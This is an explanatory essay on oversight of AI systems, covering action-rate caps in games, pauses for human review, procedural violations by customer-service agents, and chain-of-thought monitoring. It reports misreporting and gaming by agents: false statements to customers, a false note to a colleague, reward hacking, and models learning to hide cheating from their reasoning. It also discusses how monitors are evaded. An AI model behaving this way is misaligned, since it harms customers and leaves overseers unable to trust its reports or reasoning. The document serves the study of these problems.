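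The proof also requires that the stated goal leaves out only harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considered goals that also leave out benefits. Suppose half of the human actions have an unmeasured benefit of 10 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 10. People do no net harm on average, but a quantilizer might select only the harmful half. Carey proved that if the unmeasured benefits and harms can be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

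Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading goals. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the aim was to travel. The standard reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on recordings of people playing did better than the reinforcement learners at the true aim in all three tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat imitation at hopping, where Carey had 3,835 recordings, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car out of a valley and playing pinball.

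Pinball was the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. The unmeasured harm there was a trick that trapped the ball between two bumpers to score points indefinitely. Carey had only 380 recordings of pinball, so the best 1% would have been about four games, too few to train a competent player.

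## Limiting the pace of action

In the driving experiments by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, cars anchored to human behaviour drove more slowly than unanchored ones, although nobody had set them a speed. A pacing constraint controls timing directly, and designers use three kinds:

- A cap limits how fast a system can act in its environment, for example to a set number of actions per second.
- Learned timing comes from training a model on how long people took over each action.
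- A pause makes a system wait for a person at chosen points in a workflow.

Of these ways to limit pace, only learned timing is a training target. Caps and pauses act from outside the policy, so they stop working once someone removes them, although training under a cap may change the strategies a system learns.

### Caps in real-time games

Caps on the pace of action drew the most attention in 2019, when two AI systems reached the top level of professional video games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. The game runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second.

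Skipping frames also delayed the system's reactions. It received frames in bundles of four, and an unexpected event could come anywhere in a bundle. The game then ran for four more frames while the system worked out its response, so it reacted 5 to 8 frames after the event (167 to 267 milliseconds). People take about 250 milliseconds to react in controlled experiments, and probably longer during a match. Berner and colleagues skipped frames both to bring reactions closer to the human scale and to save computing time.

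Giving OpenAI Five a human-like reaction time did not make its matches against people equal. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) collects objections to the fairness of the contest. OpenAI Five could read the health of every visible unit at once, while a person has to click on each one. The AI researcher Mike Cook pointed out that, even with its reaction delay, it interrupted spells and coordinated attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people. Canaan and colleagues concluded that no completely fair comparison between people and AI systems exists for any game.

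### Average speed and short bursts

The dispute was sharper over AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) reported that the program beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. It averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking.

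Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's count was high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. *Did AlphaStar just click faster?*, a post on LessWrong, summarises an analysis by Aleksi Pietikäinen, who found that AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 actions a minute for five seconds at a time and 1,500 for fractions of a second.

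An average can hide such bursts. A program that acts at a rate of 1,000 actions a minute for five seconds (about 83 actions) and 211 a minute for the other 55 seconds still averages only about 277. If the burst comes during the decisive battle, the average does little to explain why the program won.

Pietikäinen also suggested, in a passage quoted by Boing Boing, that AlphaStar may have picked up players' habit of needless clicking from the recordings of human games it first trained on. DeepMind would then have had to raise the limit to leave room for useful actions, which would also have allowed superhuman bursts. This is speculation, though DeepMind did attribute AlphaStar's low average rate partly to its training on human games. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, judged the complaint about speed mostly correct but found the comparison harder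 to make than it looks.

In October, a second announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), described a stricter limit that DeepMind had developed with TLO. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. Each could combine a selection, a command and a target, so the game's counter could record it as up to three actions. The limit therefore allowed up to 66 counted actions in five seconds, compared with about 83 in the bursts that Pietikäinen described. Capping actions over a short window restricts bursts much better than capping an average does, but the published rule doesn't require the 22 actions to be spread evenly over the five seconds.

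Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that this version ranked above 99.8% of human players. They acknowledge that there is no universally accepted standard of fairness for such matches. TLO found the new version very fair and thought its control was no better than a human could theoretically achieve, but he had helped to set the limits.

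The cap also affected what AlphaStar learned. In a simplified version of the training, Vinyals and colleagues found that a tighter cap made the agent much weaker. A looser cap also made it weaker, possibly because it focused on precise unit control instead of learning varied strategies. TLO similarly said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at Starcraft* that AlphaStar often relied on a single type of unit and one perfectly executed attack before the limits, and explored more of the game afterwards.

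Designers can instead let an agent learn its own timing from results, but the agent may not learn human-like judgement. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026) describes agents for the fighting game Street Fighter II that chose how many frames to hold each action. They mostly chose long holds, with little regard for what was happening in the game. This worked because the game's scripted opponents are vulnerable to repetition of the same action.

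### Timing learned from chess players

How long people think about a decision suggests how difficult they find it. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) used thinking times to build Allie, a chess program trained on 91 million online blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for all their moves.

Allie takes the players' ratings and the moves so far, then predicts the next move, the number of seconds the player will spend on it, and the result of the game. Resigning is one of the moves it can predict. For each move, the training loss is

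L = −log p(m) + (t̂ − t)² + (v̂ − v)²

Here p(m) is the probability Allie gave to the player's move. The predicted and actual thinking times are t̂ and t, and the predicted and actual results are v̂ and v, with 1 for a white win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a black win. Suppose Allie gives the player's move a probability of 0.5, predicts 4 seconds when the player took 6, and predicts a result of 0.2 in a game that white wins. The loss is 0.69 + 4 + 0.64 = 5.33, and most of it comes from the timing error.

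Allie's top prediction matched the human move 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for Maia, an earlier program trained to predict human moves. Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the person resigned, and in 0.1% of those where the person played on.

The correlation between predicted and actual thinking times was 0.697, so the predictions account for about half of the variation. Allie tended to underestimate thinking times, probably because most blitz moves take less than five seconds. Suppose ten players face positions that the model cannot distinguish, and nine move after 2 seconds and the tenth after 22. The prediction with the lowest squared error is 4 seconds, which is 18 seconds too short for the tenth player.

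Zhang and colleagues then used the predicted time to decide how far Allie should look ahead:

number of continuations explored = c × t̂, rounded down

They set the constant c so that Allie explored 50 continuations per move on average. If the average predicted time were 5 seconds, c would be 10. A position that people answer in 2 seconds would get 20 continuations, and one that takes them 12 seconds would get 120.

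In a test of this, Maia and several versions of Allie played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The table shows the gap between each program's strength and its opponents', in Elo points, the standard chess rating. A program that matched every opponent would have a gap of zero.

| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Strength against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 2138 |
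| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 2136 |
| Allie with 50 continuations for every move | 80 | 166 | 2318 |
| Allie with search based on predicted time | 49 | 95 | 2528 |

The last two versions used the same amount of computation on average, so the improvement came from concentrating it where people think longest. This change made Allie a better match for strong players, but both versions predicted individual moves equally well, matching people's moves 55.9% of the time.

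Some players complained that Allie took a long time when only one move was reasonable. They knew they were playing a program, which may have affected their opinions, but such a delay serves no purpose. The training data came from fast games, so the results provide little evidence about how people pace slower decisions.

### Speed, pace and the case for pausing

Allie's thinking time helps it choose a move but doesn't give anyone a chance to check that move. Pauses in a workflow are meant to provide that chance. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) argues for such pauses. It defines speed as output per unit of time and pace as how that speed is distributed over time. Two agents that each finish 40 changes in a day have the same speed, but their pace differs if one works straight through while the other waits for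 approval of its design and then does most of the work in the afternoon.

Reichel and colleagues argue that the timing of a review determines whether it can change anything. Suppose an agent chooses a software library, builds several components around it and writes the tests. A developer who first sees the work at the end can still object to the library, but replacing it may mean redoing everything built on it. If the agent asks before building, it avoids this rework, but if it asks too early, the developer may have too little information to judge the choice. Checks at different stages also can't replace one another. For example, a careful review of the finished code won't help much if the agent misunderstood what its users needed.

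They also point out that programmers who write their own code do much of their thinking while they write. An agent can produce the code quickly, but people still need time to think, so a team that uses agents has to set that time aside.

Deliberate pacing is a proposal supported by indirect evidence. Reichel and colleagues reviewed 8 academic and 12 non-academic sources on why people choose to slow down software development. Most of these sources are based on the assumption that people write the code, so they can't show that pausing an agent improves oversight. The researchers plan to compare pauses with continuous monitoring and with review after the work is finished.

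Many organisations could tolerate some delay. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the developers of 86 agents in production or pilot use and studied 20 cases in depth between April and November 2025. Among those who answered the question about response times, 66% allowed minutes or longer, and 17% set no explicit limit. In 15 of the 20 cases, the agent could work in the background, sometimes on batches of requests overnight. Most of the other five would be hard to pause at all. A voice agent, for example, has to keep up with a conversation.

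Pan and colleagues also found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Intervening that often becomes impractical on long tasks. A task from OSWorld 2.0 takes an agent about 318 tool calls, so stopping every ten steps would require 31 interventions.

### A queue of decisions

Human reviewers' time is often scarcer than agents' time. Suppose a company's agents together make 15 consequential decisions an hour, and its one reviewer can properly assess 6. If the agents carry on without waiting, the backlog grows by 9 an hour and reaches 72 after eight hours. If they pause for review on only one decision in three, the reviewer gets 5 an hour and can keep up.

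| Rule | Sent for review in eight hours | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send every decision | 120 | 48 | 72 |
| Pause on one in three | 40 | About 40 | 80 |

The queue is stable because the company has chosen to let 80 decisions go ahead unchecked, slightly more than before. Whether this is an improvement depends on which decisions it pauses for review. Suppose 12 of the 120 contain a serious mistake, and the reviewer catches every mistake they see. The reviewer would catch about 5 by working through the backlog in order, and 4 if the agents paused on a random third. If the company can pick out a third that includes 9 of the mistakes, the reviewer catches all 9 before the agents act on them.

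A stable queue can still be slow. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the standard formula for a single queue gives an average time from request to verdict of

1 ÷ (reviews per hour − requests per hour)

If a reviewer can do 6 reviews an hour and gets 5 requests an hour, agents wait an average of an hour for a verdict, even though a review takes only ten minutes. If the agents pause on only one decision in five, the reviewer gets 3 requests an hour and the average wait falls to 20 minutes. Companies that want quick verdicts therefore need spare reviewing capacity.

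### Inattention and rubber-stamping

Reviewers can also clear the queue by looking less carefully. To review 15 decisions an hour, the reviewer in the example would have to spend 4 minutes on each instead of 10. The records would show no backlog, but the reviews might no longer catch many problems.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents already commonly produce plans, explanations and actions faster than people can meaningfully review them. Users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which it calls approval fatigue. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Pausing agents more often may therefore lead to more approvals without more oversight.

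The problem could get worse if developers train agents on those approvals. A tired reviewer may approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, and training would then reward the agent for writing more such summaries, a form of reward hacking that exploits the reviewer's inattention. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not an observed result. Much of their evidence comes from earlier research on automation, so the size of the effect with current agents is uncertain.

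The proposed remedies would make pauses for human review less frequent but more demanding. Software can check whatever requires no judgement, and an agent can complete a logical unit of work before presenting it. Reviewers can write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Organisations can plant known errors to test whether reviewers still notice them, and give those who miss them a break or other work. They can also watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, although this is workplace surveillance and a manager could misuse the data to judge performance.

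Legal requirements for human oversight don't solve the problem either. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider the oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act poorly suited to systems designed to work with little human involvement. The EU has also postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

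### Choosing when to stop

Designers could also train a model when to pause, by teaching it to recognise when a person would want to step in. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people supervising a web agent on 20 tasks each, then trained models to decide, before each action, whether the agent should continue or ask the user.

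Plain accuracy is a misleading measure here. A model that never asks is right on 85.3% of steps, because people seldom intervene, and the best trained model had the same accuracy. So the researchers also used a timing score from 0 to 1, which rewards asking at the right step and penalises asking too early. Never asking scored 0, always asking scored 0.151, and the best trained model scored 0.303. Claude 4 Sonnet, without this training, scored 0.293.

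In a small follow-up study, 16 people used an agent that asked at the moments such a model selected. On average, they rated it 36.8% higher than the original participants had rated the earlier agent. Only four people had used both versions, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gain. The training data also record when people stepped in, not when they should have, so a model trained on inattentive users would make the agent ask too rarely.

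### Reviewing later

Reichel and colleagues accept that oversight doesn't always require a delay. Developers can monitor an agent while it works or review the finished result, when they can see how the parts fit together. The disadvantage is that a mistake may by then have affected later work. A pause saves time on average if

p × R > D

where p is the chance that the review will change the decision, R is the extra rework if the reviewer catches the problem only at the end, and D is the delay. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer will reject the agent's choice of library, and replacing it later would take 10 hours. The expected saving is half an hour. A pause is worthwhile if the verdict takes 20 minutes, as it does when the agents in the queue example pause on one decision in five, but not if it takes an hour, as it does when they pause on one in three. For a change that takes an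 hour to redo, the expected saving is only 3 minutes, so later review is better in both cases.

This calculation applies only to mistakes that people can undo. Later review cannot recover a deleted database that has no backup or recall a payment that has already left the bank. David Lindner's rule for MONA, which limits each step to what people can reverse, suggests pausing before such actions and reviewing most others in batches.

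## What overseers gain from seeing the steps

Reviewing an agent's steps takes time, so it is worthwhile only if the steps reveal problems that the result hides. Two studies from 2026 looked for such problems in customer service, where agents work under a company's written rules and a program can check the final state of the company's database. In both studies, agents had often broken rules in conversations that passed the outcome check. Some of these violations did no harm, while others were as serious as overcharging a customer.

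### Successes with broken rules

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three language models on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations for an airline and an online shop. Another model plays the customer. The model being tested can look up and change records and send messages, and its instructions contain the company's policy. Its score depends mainly on whether the database ends in the right state.

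Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, looks for mismatches in the record of each conversation. Suppose a customer wants to move a $200 flight by two days, and the policy makes changes free within 24 hours of booking and charges $50 after that. The agent can go wrong in several ways even if the flight ends up on the right date:

| What the method compares | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Policy and actions | The agent changes the booking without the customer's confirmation |
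| Policy and statements about it | The agent says that changes are always free |
| Data retrieved and data reported | The agent says the fare was $150 |
| Actions claimed and actions taken | The agent says it charged no fee after charging $50 |

A judge model, GPT-5, reads the policy and the whole conversation and gives each comparison a 1 if it finds no mismatch and a 0 if it finds one. Two more checks cover whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered their questions. Cao and colleagues then multiply the results:

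adjusted success = success × c₁ × c₂ × … × c₆

Each c is the mark for one check, so a single 0 turns a success into a failure. A success that fails any check is called a corrupt success.

| Model | Customers | Success | Success with every check passed | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
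| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The checks change which model looks better. Mistral completed more of the shop's tasks than Kimi, but Kimi completed more without a violation. The checks also make the agents look much less reliable. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts at 58% of the shop's tasks, but at only 24% when violations counted as failures.

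The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline conversations and agreed with the judge on 124, which means the judge raised few false alarms there. This check didn't measure how many violations the judge missed, so the true rates could be higher. GPT-5 was also judging its own conversations, which may have helped its score.

### Turning instructions into checks

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, take the checks from the agent's own instructions. Their tool, AgentPex, works in four stages:

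1. A language model reads the instructions and the descriptions of the agent's tools, and lists every explicit rule. For an airline agent it found 68 rules about what the agent may say and 36 about the order of its actions.
2. The model reads the customer's request and predicts which tools the agent should use, in what order, and where the task should end.
3. Judge models compare the conversation with each group of rules and with the predicted plan, and score each from 0 to 100.
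4. AgentPex takes a weighted average of the scores. If a score in a critical category is lower than the average, that score becomes the overall score.

In the last stage, as in Cao and colleagues' multiplication, good marks elsewhere can't make up for a serious failure. An agent that gets 40 in a critical category scores at most 40 overall, while one failed check in Procedure-Aware Evaluation reduces the score to zero.

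Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 conversations from a newer version of the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect outcome score in 58 of its conversations, and AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of those 58.

In a small manual check, people agreed that all 13 violations they reviewed were real. They also traced ten extracted rules back to the instructions. Nine were accurate, and the tenth had lost a condition that limited when it applied. Such an error could make an agent look disobedient when it had followed its instructions.

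The outcome check is still needed alongside AgentPex, because some mistakes show up only in the database and others only in the conversation. AgentPex's score for what the agent said averaged 57 in failed tasks and 70 in successful ones, and a cut-off of 65 identified only 48% of the failures.

### Which violations did harm

A violation occurred in 48 of 58 successful conversations, but Sharma and colleagues found that one rule accounted for 449 of the 723 violations in Claude's conversations. The rule told Claude not to write to the customer and use a tool in the same message. Breaking it seldom matters to the customer, unless Claude announces an action that the tool then fails to carry out.

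The two studies contain violations of very different weight:

| What the agent did | Study | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Told a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense" | Sharma and colleagues | None |
| Added $248 and $259 correctly without the required calculator | Sharma and colleagues | None on that occasion |
| Changed accounts without checking the customer's identity | Sharma and colleagues | Strangers could alter someone's account |
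| Gave a total of $282 when the retrieved prices came to $542 | Cao and colleagues | The customer agrees to the wrong price |
| Charged $209 after the customer had agreed to $69 | Cao and colleagues | The customer overpays |
| Said a flight left at 5 p.m. when it left at 11 p.m. | Cao and colleagues | The customer waits six hours at the airport |

The second and fourth rows show why it is hard to dismiss a rule as a formality. Requiring a calculator helps only with sums the model would otherwise get wrong, but the company can't know in advance which those are. A rule against remarking on someone's itinerary has no comparable purpose, at least in that conversation.

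Some violations do harm only after the agent has finished. In one of Cao and colleagues' cases, a customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but then passed her to a human colleague and wrote in a note to the colleague that she was a Gold member. The database hadn't changed, so the agent got full marks. A colleague who trusted the note might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

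Cases like this are partly a reason to improve outcome checks. A wrong departure time is a result for the customer, so a test that covered what customers end up believing would catch it without judging the agent's method. But if the agent skips an identity check and the customer happens to be genuine, the result is correct, and overseers can tell only from the steps that the agent would have done the same for an impostor.

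The outcome check can also penalise good service. One customer wanted to cancel a flight because of a family emergency. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel the ticket, change its date or add insurance, then offered her a new booking for $186, which she accepted. The simulation ended before GPT-5 could make the booking, and it got full marks. If it had made the booking, it would have scored zero, because the benchmark's designers expected only a refusal and treated any change to the database as a failure. The transcript also shows a real lapse, as GPT-5 had tried to transfer the customer after she said she didn't want a transfer.

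Neither headline figure measures harm. Procedure-Aware Evaluation treats every violation as equally disqualifying, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk instead. Sharma and colleagues expect developers to stop paying attention if a tool lists stylistic slips alongside security failures. They also want instructions to separate requirements from advice. That separation would matter in training too. If designers rewarded Claude for committing fewer violations, it could earn most of the reward by splitting its messages in two, and skipping an identity check would reduce the reward no more than remarking on an itinerary.

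### Presented steps and private reasoning

Current advice on training seems contradictory. OpenAI's 2023 work on process supervision favoured rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, yet the company now has a policy against grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that reading a model's reasoning can reveal an intention to misbehave, but that this opportunity may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

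Both pieces of advice can be right because they apply to different kinds of text. Presented steps are what a model delivers as part of its work or does in the world, such as the lines of a proof, a message to a customer or a change to a booking. Private reasoning is what a model writes for its own use before it answers or acts, and developers read it as evidence about the model.

| Text | Why people read it | What training can safely reward |
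|---|---|---|
| A proof or worked solution | It is the product | Correct steps |
| Messages, tool use and notes to colleagues | They affect other people | Accuracy and compliance with the rules |
| A plan submitted for approval | The overseer has to decide on it | A sound plan, as in MONA |
| Private reasoning | It may reveal what the model is doing and why | Not a reassuring appearance |

In 2023 there was less need to distinguish a model's worked solution from its chain of thought, because they were usually the same text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains what changed. When a user asks a chat model to think step by step, the reasoning is part of the answer, so the usual standards of politeness and harmlessness apply to it. Developers train newer reasoning models to write their thoughts before answering. If the reward depends only on the answer, training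 favours whatever thoughts lead to a good answer and puts no direct pressure on them to be presentable.

In the earlier example of 12 × 15, if the model hands in a solution with the line 12 × 5 = 50, that line is an error in the finished work and a designer should penalise it. If the line appears in private reasoning and the model then corrects it, the slip did no harm. If the model writes in its private reasoning that the program checks only the final number, the designers have learned something important about both the model and their reward. They would lose that information if they trained the model not to write such things.

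The boundary between product and evidence isn't always this clear. When a model's only written output is its worked solution, that solution is both, and rewarding it may make it less useful as evidence of how the model worked. That loss is worth accepting for proofs and customer messages, because someone will rely on them.

### Why a reward for appearance removes information

Suppose a coding model earns 1.0 when it cheats on a test and 0.4 on average when it tries honestly. The designers add a grader that reads the private reasoning and subtracts 0.5 if it mentions cheating:

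| Behaviour | Reward with penalised reasoning | Reward with penalised cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheating that the reasoning mentions | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention | 1.0 | 0.3 |

However large the penalty on its reasoning, the model still gets the most reward by cheating without mentioning it there. The last column shows the rewards if the designers can detect the cheating from the model's actions and subtract 0.7 for it. Honesty then gets the highest reward, and the model gains nothing by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning.

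OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports an experiment in which penalising models' "bad thoughts" left most of their misbehaviour in place and taught them to hide their intent.

Google later measured a similar effect, according to the Gemini 4 Argon safety card quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small training run, separate from any production model, the reward process had access to the model's thoughts. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words associated with hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the thoughts hidden from the reward process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

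These figures imply that a clean chain of thought, one that never mentions hacking, becomes weaker evidence of honest work. Suppose the model hacks 10% of tasks at the start and 12.6% at the end, a rise of 26%, and its reasoning is always clean when it works honestly. Out of 100 tasks, about 1.1 are hacks with clean reasoning at the start and 4.6 at the end. The chance that a solution with clean reasoning is a hack therefore rises from 1.2% to 5.0%. An overseer who looked only at the reasoning would see fewer mentions of hacking and might conclude that the model had improved.

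Designers can also distort reasoning without grading it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which a model learned to hack its reward. Only one run used a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its earlier version. The model from that run produced reasoning that didn't match its actions, while the other model's reasoning did. One possible explanation is that the penalty also applied to the reasoning, keeping it close to that of a model that didn't hack. With only one run of each kind, the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to check for this effect before applying such a penalty to private reasoning.

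A reward can also aim at information directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train models to increase the mutual information between the reasoning and the output:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H(output) is an overseer's uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(output | reasoning) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model cheats on half of its tasks, the overseer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it cheated on the next one. Reading the reasoning removes the whole bit if it always reveals whether the model cheated, but even responsible-sounding reasoning removes none of it if it reads the same in both cases.

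Anwar and colleagues tested this method on three models with deliberately degraded reasoning and recovered most or all of the lost monitorability (how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing). It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models with undamaged reasoning. The results weaken the case for any blanket rule against training private reasoning, because the effect depends on which property the training rewards. However, the method ties the reasoning to the model's output, so it gives the model no direct reason to reveal a motive that hasn't yet affected any output.

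### Chains of thought graded by accident

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its own policy by giving some graders access to models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. The graders were language models that scored transcripts. OpenAI found the mistake with a new automated system that searches past training runs. Among released models, the mistake affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and every Instant model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but it did not reach GPT-5.5.

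OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no measurable effect on the rewards. It also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it repeated the training, again without a change in the score. It also ran experiments on how much grading it takes to alter a model's reasoning. All but one of these exposed more samples to grading than the training of any released model had. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

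Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a draft and published an outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI and estimates that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is rare but important kinds of reasoning. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model's reasoning mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those, and the grader lowered the reward only then. That would be about 15 trajectories in a million (the review gives 150, which seems to be a mistake). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in its average reward or monitorability score. The reviewer thought this unlikely, at perhaps 3%. OpenAI's staff also thought it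 unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

The comparison of graders was too coarse to exclude this. Two graders that can't see the reasoning will occasionally disagree if their instructions differ slightly, so the comparison could miss a 1% effect from seeing it. If the training run contained ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, up to 1.5 billion of them could have had a distorted reward. Whether that is enough to change a model depends on the scale of the training, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. OpenAI also didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

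According to the review, the evidence is reasonable for readers who trust OpenAI but "absolutely not convincing" for anyone who suspects selective reporting. That is a serious limitation for a safety claim, though OpenAI added several missing details after Redwood asked for them.

Anthropic had made the same mistake as OpenAI, accidentally exposing chains of thought to the reward process in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised Anthropic's procedures and praised OpenAI, which had not yet disclosed its own mistake, for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure. Outsiders who had followed the subject closely could not tell from the models' behaviour that the chains of thought had been graded,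 and neither could OpenAI until it built a tool to look for it.

The reviewer warned against focusing only on these accidents. Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, so a fault in one model's reasoning may pass to the next. Rewarding answers that look good can also change the reasoning that comes before them. Either could have a larger effect than a grader that received 1.5% of the trajectories.

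### Where reasoning monitors stand

Reading private reasoning has been worth protecting because it works better than the main alternative. For its 2025 evaluation, OpenAI built 13 tests of how well a monitor can predict what a model did, using three designs:

- **Interventions** change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the behaviour.
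- **Process tests** use problems with only a few possible solutions, which experts list in advance. The monitor has to work out which one the model used.
- **Outcome tests** use properties that the researchers can measure independently, such as whether a program cheats.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning usually made a model easier to monitor. Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs had little effect on how easy the models were to monitor, apart from an early improvement. Even with access to the reasoning, monitors did very poorly on one test, which was about flattery of the user.

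The outlook had worsened by the end of 2026. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two abilities that could make private reasoning less useful to an overseer: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning looks like, for instance when a user asks for a particular style.

Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass, so on a hard problem it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. The written steps are informative because the model needs them. A model that can do more computation in each pass can leave out more steps.

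OpenAI found that this ability grows as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity, where lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 1/4, for example, has a perplexity of 4. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence of the same link from several sources. Developers lower perplexity to make models more capable in general, so they can't easily avoid this side effect. Some architectural changes add to it.

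Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can strengthen the second ability. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually high control over its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for it didn't exist yet.

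These findings are consistent with OpenAI's 2025 result that reinforcement learning did little damage, because the earlier study measured how well monitors worked, while the later one measured what models could do if they had a reason to. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that more capable models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. There is also some direct evidence. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the system card for OpenAI's Astra reports that its chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

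Developers can slow this decline by giving up some performance. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and the smaller model's reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the loss of capability a monitorability tax, and the longer reasoning also takes more computation. The researchers trained each model only once and tested them on maths, science and coding, so it is uncertain how much capability would be lost on other tasks.

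### When faithful steps help an overseer

Process-faithfulness helps oversight when the steps really drive the result, the overseer can judge them, and the judgement comes in time to act on.

Actions meet the first of these conditions automatically, because a cancelled booking is cancelled whatever the agent was thinking, but written analysis may not. One of Kim and colleagues' outcome-trained chess models usually contradicted its own analysis, so an overseer could have learned little from it about the model's next move. Cao and colleagues report that the agent that gave a 5 p.m. departure time had converted the time correctly in its private reasoning and made the error only in its message to the customer, so an overseer who read only the reasoning would have missed it. Interventions like OpenAI's are the best available test of this condition, since they show whether the reasoning reflects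 a known influence on the result.

Whether an overseer can judge a step depends on the step and on how often things go wrong. A judge model can check an agent's behaviour against a written refund policy, but Procedure-Aware Evaluation can't detect breaches of the unwritten standards that experienced staff follow. Experts need many minutes to mark each step of hard mathematics.

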